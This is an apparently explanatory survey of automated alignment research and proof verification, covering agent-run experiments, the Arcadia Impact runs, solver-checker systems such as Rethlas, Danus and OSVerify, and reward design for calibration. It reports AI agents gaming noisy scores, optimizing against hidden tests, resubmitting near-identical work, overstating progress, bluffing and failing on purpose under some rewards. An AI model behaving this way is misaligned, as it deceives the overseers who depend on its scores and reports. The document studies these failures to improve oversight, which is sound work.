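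A last experiment came closer to the plan of having one generation of models align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so there was no separate test like the one on the small models.

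A monitor found cheating in only 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on a high score might try harder.

### What a clear score leaves open

The August study shows that agents can improve a model on a fault that people have already described and learned to measure. This is a real contribution to alignment, and it counts against any claim that agents can't do useful work in the field. But it does little to weaken the main premises of Bowkis and colleagues. People chose the ten faults, wrote or selected the benchmarks, and will have to decide what a 65% score implies about a model's behavior after release. Chen and colleagues say that the results may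 not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to attract attention.

The study's check for side effects shows how a sensible rule can miss a pattern by judging each result separately. The agents' methods had to preserve general abilities, and the check rejected a method only if its score on one of three benchmarks fell by clearly more than chance could explain. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an account of the same study with fuller appendices, that the ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so every method passed. But ten drops out of ten would be surprising if the methods had no effect on this ability, even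 given that the tests used the same questions and some of the same models. The researchers acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in general abilities but not a smaller loss.

The evidence is also limited because Claude models proposed the methods, looked for cheating, and ran and graded the Petri audits. Many of the benchmarks had fixed rules or other graders, so the results don't all depend on Claude's judgment. But if Claude models share a blind spot about subtle deception, for example, an agent could leave such deception in place and the auditor could miss it.

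*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running alignment experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The same people often do both, and designing the measurement is often the hardest part. The Anthropic studies automated the experiments. Conceptual research has no reliable signal of progress, so a high score on experiments is weak evidence of how well agents would judge their progress on conceptual research.

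Slow experiments may also hold back alignment research. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious faults will appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment on them slow and expensive. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities even if agents were equally good at both kinds of research.

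### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Three case studies from Arcadia Impact, an AI safety group, compare tasks with clearer and vaguer goals. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for around 16 hours, submitted a couple of hundred results, and saw their scores on a shared leaderboard. Partway through, the researchers copied the agents' conversations and asked each copy what it was trying to do. A judge model then rated how closely each answer matched what the researchers wanted. The agents could have lied, and the question may have influenced their answers.

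| Task | Score | What most of the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a model sets of invented concepts | Accuracy on hidden data | Improved the score steadily |
| Give a model a hidden behavior that survives further training | Persistence of the behavior, but the score reached its maximum almost at once | Made harder tests and found a method that passed them |
| Gather evidence for a blog post defending a set opinion | Ratings from a language model | Resubmitted nearly the same post |

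The first run looked like a success, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused. But interviews showed that one had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another had started optimizing directly against the hidden test, and a third had made more than ten nearly identical submissions hoping for a lucky score. The overall result still held, but someone who has several hundred submissions to read and already expects good news can be satisfied with a rising score and miss problems like these.

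On the vaguest task, the post hardly changed over about 150 submissions. The agents found that the ratings were noisy and spent their time trying to get a high one by chance. When the researchers asked them to do proper research, the agents kept following the original instruction to maximize the score. A second run with a different Claude model went much the same way, although its interviews revealed some real research that the researcher had missed after dismissing the whole run. One agent in that run, whose session had restarted, went to collect new data but returned to chasing the score after losing first place on the leaderboard. The preset conclusion may have encouraged the agents to take the task less seriously.

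The second task was the most successful of the three even though its score had stopped being useful, so the other two runs may not mean that agents need a clear score. Arcadia Impact attributes the success to the fact that nobody could climb any higher on the leaderboard, which freed the agents to work on the actual problem. A rerun produced the same behavior. Another explanation is that the agents could still check their own progress by training a model further and seeing whether the hidden behavior survived, while no similar experiment could establish whether a blog post was right. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

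Even in the successful run, the agents' descriptions of their work gradually became almost unreadable. A real result is of limited use in a safety assessment if nobody can follow it.

### Replies to the argument

One practical response is to give agents only work that has a trustworthy score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends building many more such tasks for AI safety, so that researchers have time for the questions that are hard to measure. The Anthropic studies are good evidence that this would help. People would still have to judge what the scores mean, and Bowkis and colleagues expect them to make systematic errors too, but the agents' errors wouldn't be added to theirs.

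A more ambitious reply is to split a hard judgment into parts that people can check. In one version, called debate, two models argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But they say some parts will still need judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about a large one. They also say existing methods have no good way to combine answers that are probabilities with shared errors. Splitting the work also raises the standard each part must meet. If a conclusion needs 100 parts to be right, and each is 99.5% likely to be right with independent errors, the chance that all of them are right is only 61%.

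Independent replication is good at catching slips and lucky runs, but less good at catching errors that come from shared assumptions. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten results that are each 80% reliable, half of the errors are slips and half come from a false assumption, and a second team repeats every experiment. If the team catches 90% of both kinds of error, the surviving results are about 98% reliable, and the chance that ten of them all hold rises from 11% to 78%. If the team shares the false assumption and catches only 90% of the slips, the surviving results are 88% reliable, and the chance rises only to 28%.

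A useful replication therefore needs a team that approaches the problem differently, and more copies of the same agent may not do that. In the August study, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. In Arcadia Impact's blog-post task, two runs with different Claude models independently used the same unusual statistic as their main evidence. Using models from several companies, different data and different kinds of experiment should help, though nobody can be sure that this removes every shared assumption.

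Bowkis and colleagues also suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new experiments that people can study closely, which would make hidden connections between results easier to see. They would score this summary by how well another agent could use it to predict the original conclusions. But if those conclusions were wrong for a shared reason, a summary with a perfect score would repeat the error.

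People might also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. A company that knows its agents are overconfident could treat a reported 95% confidence as 80%, and would then be less likely to release a model on weak evidence. But the right discount is hard to find without knowing how past estimates turned out, and lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't show which results are wrong. Discounting would also make the research less valuable, since a million papers that nobody fully believes may influence a decision no more than a few thousand trusted ones.

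More hopefully, Anthropic suggests that if agents discover better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones, researchers could use those methods to train agents to judge vaguer kinds of research. It would be hard to confirm that the training worked, because a method can succeed on tasks with known answers and still fail on open questions. The April method did not help a production model, which shows that even a change of scale can make a method fail.

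Most of these safeguards need careful human work, which companies have a strong incentive to reduce. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude already spends around 80% of its session time waiting for a person to respond.

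## Separating the checker from the solver

When agents produce more work than people can read, another model can review it first and pass on only the work it accepts. Many research systems now have a solver, which writes a proof or runs an experiment, and a separate checker, which judges the result. The checker may be a fresh session of the same model, a different model, or a program such as Lean. In each case, a claim that the work is complete no longer rests only on the solver's own opinion.

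### What a fresh session changes

A solver that reviews its work in the same session still has its earlier reasoning in context, including any mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, then had them solve the same puzzle. Even after correctly labeling the draft as wrong, a model usually did worse than with no draft. Some models partly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse. A checker in a fresh session doesn't have this history. It also has the narrower job of finding a flaw in a proof rather than finding a proof.

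Having a model check its work in a fresh session may not help much by itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Fresh sessions of the same model scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, and the difference could be due to chance.

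Models can also miss errors that they rarely make themselves. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors when it checked proofs. Checkers often accept steps that lack a full argument. In an example from *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The checking model accepted the step, but human annotators caught the mistake.

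### Why two copies can miss the same error

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check one another's answers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker helps by its "verifier gain":

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose half of a solver's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones because it misses the same mistakes the solver does, only 53% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 3 points.

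Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked a model from another family. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Stronger solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Gains from self-checking may be small partly because reasoning models already check themselves as they work. The experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in the leading models.

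A model might also accept its own errors more often simply because they are more convincing than other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had given to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each solver's errors were.

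Adding a reviewer from another developer can therefore help. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer. Models from different developers also share errors. Song cites a study of over 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

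### Rethlas: one author and one referee

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) describes Rethlas, a system for research mathematics in which two agents work in a simple loop, one writing proofs and the other checking them. The generator writes a proof as a series of lemmas ending in the theorem. It keeps notes between rounds, including examples, counterexamples and failed approaches. The verifier starts each round in a fresh session and receives the proof and its references, but no record of how the generator arrived at them.

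The verifier checks each deduction and looks up each cited theorem to confirm that it exists, applies here, and uses its terms in the same sense as the proof does. It also looks for assumptions that the proof never uses, because an unused assumption may mean part of the argument is missing. If the verifier finds any error or gap, it sends a report back to the generator, and the loop continues until it finds none.

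These checks target the invented and misused citations that were common in First Proof. But both agents ran on GPT-5.4, so the model's blind spots remained even though a fresh session removed the generator's history. Rethlas solved a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 2014, and a companion agent converted the proof into a form that Lean accepted.

A strict rule can also cause an error. Shurui Liu, a Stanford mathematician who worked on Rethlas, describes a proof about algebraic groups that depended on a theorem in a copyrighted book. Rethlas has to quote every outside result in full, which would have meant reproducing protected text. The proof was right, but the agent cited a freely available survey instead of the book, and the survey's version of the theorem left out the part the proof needed.

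Liu gives several reasons why a simple loop isn't enough for harder problems. It follows one approach at a time, whereas a mathematician collects small results and changes strategy as they come in. Several approaches may contribute to one proof, but a single document can't easily hold them all, and two agents can't safely edit it at once. The generator has to reread the whole draft every round, even when it needs only the statement of a lemma. Having one author and one referee also leaves little room to use more computing power for writing or checking.

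### Danus and Pharos: a shared store of verified facts

*Danus* (Jihao Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses these limits by having three to nine workers build a shared "fact graph". Each fact is a statement with a proof, linked to the earlier facts that the proof uses. A worker can add a fact only if a fresh session of the verifier accepts its proof, and the main agent, which assigns the work, can't add facts. If a fact later turns out to be wrong, the system removes it and everything that depends on it. The search ends when the target statement, or its refutation, becomes a fact.

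Danus also restricts how the agents report progress. A separate agent writes the progress reports from the problem and the verified mathematics alone, and it may not estimate progress as a number. Liu and colleagues added such rules because, without them, a model would describe an argument with one unproved condition as "essentially complete". In its summaries, the main agent must also classify each stalled approach as either a failure of the method or evidence that the statement is false. The alarm agent in the shadow evaluations confused the two when it concluded from six failed methods that no method could work.

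Long proofs need an extremely reliable verifier. In the largest Danus run, on a problem about matroids (structures that generalize linear independence), the final theorem depended on 664 facts. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be 0.999⁶⁶⁴, or about 51%. For a 95% chance, each fact's chance of being wrong could be at most about 1 in 13,000.

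Liu and colleagues report that the verifier almost never accepted a flawed proof, and that most of its few errors came from trusting faulty references. In one run, the argument relied on a wrong definition from a reference, and the system had to withdraw 23 facts after people pointed out the error. In the matroid problem, experts found that one lemma lacked a valid proof, although the lemma was true. These errors could be repaired, but finding them took expert time. Results that Danus produced in a day or two typically took a week or two to check.

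Checking every fact doesn't ensure that the system has solved the right problem. The matroid problem required an object with whole-number coefficients, but Danus declared itself finished after constructing one with fractional coefficients. It solved the intended version only after people pointed out the difference. Turning the facts into a readable paper introduced further errors, because condensing several proofs into one creates unchecked steps. Danus therefore runs the finished paper through the verifier as well.

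Pharos is a redesign of Danus for stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra. Its workers spend an hour or two on each fact instead of about ten minutes, and its main agent keeps a board showing the status of every approach. In one run of nearly 20 hours, Pharos found a new proof in algebraic geometry without human help. It verified 273 facts, but the final proof used only four. The matroid run verified 3,157 facts and needed 664 of them. So a growing collection of verified facts is weak evidence that a proof is close.

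### Who made the comparisons

The matroid problem offers the closest comparison between a simple loop and a shared store of facts. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress on it, and Rethlas failed three times. Danus solved the fractional version, then the intended one. Liu and colleagues credit how the agents were organized, since Rethlas and Danus used the same models to write and check proofs. But Danus also had seven workers running over five days, Claude Opus 4.8 as its planner, and 13 consultations with GPT-5.5 Pro. The experiment doesn't show how Rethlas would have done with the same resources.

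The choice of problem also favored Danus over the plain model. Shurui Liu learned of the problem from a mathematician who had already found that GPT-5.5 Pro couldn't prove the results. Liu helped build Rethlas, Danus, Pharos and the checker OSVerify, and describes the notes comparing them as biased.

Outside referees found a smaller advantage for other scaffolds in the second round of First Proof, where the best scaffold solved only one more problem than GPT-5.5 Pro alone. Danus may help more with long proofs than with the short proofs in that test.

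### OSVerify: proposing errors, then testing them

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied the same separation of roles to the task of checking. Their system, OSVerify, relies on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one.

The error proposer examines the whole solution, then splits it in half, and splits each half again, looking for mistakes in every part. It always has the full solution as context so that it doesn't misread a passage. The validator then judges each proposed error separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

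Suppose the proposer lists three errors, which receive 1, 3 and 14 votes out of 16. The solution's score is 14/16, or 88%, so OSVerify rejects it at a threshold of 80%. The proposer can therefore raise many false alarms without much harm, as long as the validator recognizes them.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a single judgment of the whole solution and with voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times. They used known problems and chose two weak models to imitate work too hard for the checker to solve. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones.

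| Model and method | Putnam contest | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |
| gpt-5-mini, single judge | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini, voting | 58% | 83% | 43% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 83% | 86% | 60% |

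The single judge's scores are zero because it rejected more than 5% of the right solutions and has no threshold to adjust, so it could meet the 5% limit only by accepting everything. But with a limit of 10%, the gpt-oss-120b judge rejected 43% of the wrong First Proof solutions. OSVerify makes more calls to the model than voting does, but it also did better on First Proof when both methods used the same number of tokens.

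The exact percentages are fragile because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they reported the results. The First Proof set has only 35 correct solutions, so the 5% limit allows just one false rejection. On the Putnam problems, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b fell from 70% to 0% when no false rejections were allowed. But choosing thresholds this way also favors voting, so it doesn't explain why OSVerify did better.

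Rejecting more wrong solutions saves reviewers' time. When 2% of solutions are right, a reviewer without a checker reads 50 for each right one. By the base-rate formula, a checker that passes 95% of right solutions and rejects wrong ones as often as gpt-oss-120b did on First Proof would reduce this to about 34 with voting and about 23 with OSVerify. Even with OSVerify, about 22 of the 23 solutions the reviewer reads would still be wrong.

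### Errors in eleven preprints and a much-reviewed proof

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in real research. It found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed them, but all eleven main conclusions still held after correction. A list of confirmed mistakes doesn't show how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss.

A proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years, gives a more direct comparison. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no errors in an early draft over twelve rounds of review. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that the human authors had also missed and suggested repairs in the three places it affected.

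If each of the twelve reviews had an independent 20% chance of noticing the error, the chance that all of them would miss it was 0.8¹², or about 7%. Either the error was very hard for each reviewer to see, or the reviewers tended to miss the same things. In either case, more reviews of the same kind would have helped little, while a different way of searching found the error. This is only one case, and Liu is an author of both the proof and OSVerify.

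In another case, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-written proof that Codex had already reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three more reviews. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof again.

Work from outside this group gives some support. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a different system, which checks each step separately, on 21 proofs that experts had already judged. The system rejected every invalid proof, including some that made false mathematics look convincing, but failed to verify three valid ones.

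### What Lean settles

Lean does not share the solver's blind spots, because it checks proofs against fixed rules instead of judging whether an argument looks convincing. If a proof passes, it establishes the formal statement, whichever model wrote it.

A careful setup also has to stop the solver from tampering with the check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asks agents to prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures in Lean. It keeps the official statement of each conjecture and a clean copy of Lean where the agent can't reach them. The final check rejects a submission that changes the statement, redefines one of its terms, or adds an assumption. People then have to trust only the program that compares the statements, the isolated environment it runs in, and the small core of Lean.

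Deciding whether the formal statement matches the intended problem still takes judgment. Bloom chose which version of each conjecture to use and reviewed the 18 that an automated system had translated into Lean. Choosing and reviewing statements takes much less work than checking a long proof, but a mistake could make every later success meaningless.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model silently corrected the error, and Lean accepted the result.

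Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force. One written lemma bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They say only that Lean hasn't confirmed the written lemma, not that it is false. The Lean proof of the main theorem still stands, but the mismatch matters to anyone who wants to reuse the lemma.

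Lean also gives no partial credit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, an agent that reduces a conjecture to another famous open problem gets zero. It also gets zero for a correct argument that it can't express in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard result. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other models solved none, so the scores don't show which of those four came closest.

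Counting verified lemmas doesn't solve this, because the last unproved lemma may be as hard as the original problem.

### What can check an experiment?

Experimental research has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can confirm from a finite set of runs that a method works in general. Agents can still test their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents tried to do so on command-line tasks over 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. An agent that writes its own test may leave out whatever it forgot while solving the task, as Claude Fable 5 did when it scored "41/41" on its own incomplete list of experiments.

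A held-out test, which uses data or benchmarks that the agent never sees, avoids this problem. But the test loses its value if the agent sees the result and tries again, because it can then keep an attempt that scored well by chance.

Replication catches other errors, depending on how much of the experiment someone repeats. Running the same code with new seeds shows whether a result was luck, but it repeats any bug in the code. Rewriting the code from a description of the method can expose the bug, but not whether the method measures the wrong thing. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a system for economic theory with a separate verifier, warns that a flawed lemma accepted by both solver and verifier would go unnoticed. A numerical check that used only one seed could also hide an error, and the system's own simulations used only one.

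Criteria fixed in advance prevent an agent from deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. Suppose an agent tests ten useless ideas, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point around a known baseline average. If a single run at least one point above the baseline counts as success, the chance that at least one idea succeeds is 82%. If the average of five runs must be at least one point above the baseline, the chance falls to 12%. An idea that is truly two points better would still pass 99% of the time.

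The agent must not be able to change such a rule, just as it can't change the official statement in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In the shadow evaluations, a subagent could waive the minimum time for exploration, so the rule didn't prevent the agent from rushing. The number of runs must also come from a log the agent can't edit, because both write-ups in InnovationEval left out important details about reruns. A fixed criterion can still measure the wrong thing, so someone other than the agent needs to review it before the experiments begin.

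## Training models to judge their own work

Training can make a solver less likely to make false claims, whereas a separate checker can only reject them after the solver has made them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or judge gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward behavior more common. How a model learns to describe its own work therefore depends on which descriptions earn the most reward.

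### When a claim pays

Suppose an agent can either claim a solution or decline. A right claim earns 1 point, a wrong claim loses c points, and declining earns 0. If the claim has a chance q of being right, its expected reward is q − (1 − q)·c, so claiming pays when

q > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong claim is 1 point, making a claim raises the expected score only when the claim is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is 9 points, the claim must be more than 90% likely to be right. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough, so an agent with a 2% chance of having proved a conjecture would do best to announce a proof.

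In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks encourage models to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer, so developers who aim for high scores end up favoring guesses. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

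The 2025 paper proposes that existing benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state in their instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. Its argument is based on how benchmarks are scored, and it reports no training experiment. The prompt for ChatGPT in the second round of First Proof was more extreme than the existing benchmarks because it told the model not to return without a complete proof.

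### Paying for an answer nobody can check

A developer can also reward a model for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance. But the model can earn this reward without trying to solve anything.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards of this kind, which give points for one of the possible answers without checking it. In one experiment, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it reports a bug, it has to give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the model gets b points whenever it says that it is. When a function has a bug, the model can therefore say that it is correct and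 get b points for certain, or look for the bug and get r points if it finds a failing input.

If the search succeeds with probability q, it has a higher expected reward than bluffing when q·r > b. One of the coding models found a failing input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven setups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics as well as coding. The model never ended up bluffing on most problems in runs where q·r started above b. It usually did in runs where q·r started below b, although a few of these runs recovered because training raised q in time.

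Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite problem. When q·r was three times b, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A reward for finding faults can therefore teach a checker to report faults that don't exist.

On one set of logic puzzles, a model learned to bluff during reinforcement learning, but a probe trained beforehand could still extract the right answer from the model's activations, so the model still had the information but had stopped reporting it.

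The rule is hard to satisfy on open problems. If an agent solves 2% of them, the reward for a solution has to be more than 50 times the reward for declining. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for real attempts and lowering it once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles, this kept the model honest at least 67% of the time, compared with at most 47% when they used the lower reward throughout. The method works only if the success rate rises during training.

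### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A penalty with a fixed threshold teaches a model when to claim and when to decline, but not to report how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give both an answer and a probability p that the answer is right. Their reward adds a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

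reward = y − (p − y)²

If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q − [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when the stated probability p equals the true probability q, and it lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27. The highest average reward, q², rises with q, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

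This reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that rewards of this type amount to averaging a model's score over many quizzes with different confidence thresholds. A model that states 70% confidence gets the average score it would earn by answering in every quiz with a threshold below 70% and declining in the rest.

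The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because a model can always be well calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under three different rewards. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all three.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 80% likely to be right | Honest attempt, 30% likely to be right |
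|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Minus squared error only | −0.16 | −0.21 |

With the second reward, a model scores higher on average by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 50%. With the third, this is true unless success is certain.

Tan and colleagues found that models learn to fail in this way. When they trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. On one set of questions, training for correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on the easy questions and 21% on the hard ones, while training with the doubled error term gave 53% and 10%. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The balanced reward from Damani and colleagues mostly kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

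A bad incentive doesn't always produce the bad behavior. On one mathematics dataset, the doubled error term barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. But the risk is greatest on open problems, because nearly all of them are problems the model has less than a 50% chance of solving.

### What calibration training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the paragraphs, which left many questions without the information needed to answer them. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including ones on trivia, science and mathematics.

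The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The "separate classifier" is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error | Other tasks: AUROC |
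|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone left the model's confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding the squared error almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. Much of that gain could come from learning the base rate, since a model that always gave 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24, against 0.21 for the trained model. But the trained model's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence also carried some information about which answers were right.

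On the other tasks, the calibration error was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. A model trained on mathematics showed a similar gap, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. All these tasks had known answers, and open research is probably further from the training data than any of them.

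The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. When prompted to analyze its uncertainty, the model trained for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA, down from 0.37 without the prompt. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

Hathidara used a similar reward for agents, scoring the confidence stated at each step against the outcome of the whole attempt. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. The agent again learned a base rate, as its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. It also learned to tell from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it got no better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In text adventure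 games, it improved at this during the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full attempt.

### Training a model to admit faults in its proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so someone has to judge the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge its own proofs. They had noticed that a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker could easily find the flaws. Their training had four steps.

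1. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A model learned to check proofs by listing their faults and predicting these scores.
2. The checker could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. With this added to the reward, the average quality of the first checker's reports, as rated by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores stayed equally accurate.
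3. The proof generator learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The first checker scored the proof, and the second rated the assessment.
4. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find. The researchers ran the first checker many times on each new proof and used the second to confirm any faults it reported. The resulting labels served as training data for a better checker, and in the last two rounds they replaced human labels entirely.

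The generator's reward in the third step was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

The table shows the reward when the written assessment gets full marks for quality.

| Checker's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
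| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that admits its proof is worthless earns a reward of 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect earns nothing. A good proof earns far more, so the model has no incentive to fail on purpose. But the reward doesn't train the model to state probabilities. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, the model earns most on average by giving itself a 1. The reward therefore favors claiming a complete proof whenever the chance that it is correct exceeds 50%, which is a low threshold for an open problem.

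DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, as judged by experts. Shao and colleagues say that on problems it did not fully solve, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. When it chose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs were much better than average. This result is weaker evidence of good judgment, because the checker that rated the proofs came from the same training process.

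In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied this method's reward but removed the part for self-assessment. Their system used panels of model judges to select its proofs and scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, reaching the gold-medal threshold. A model can evidently learn to write strong proofs without a reward for admitting faults, although the result doesn't show whether such a reward would have helped.

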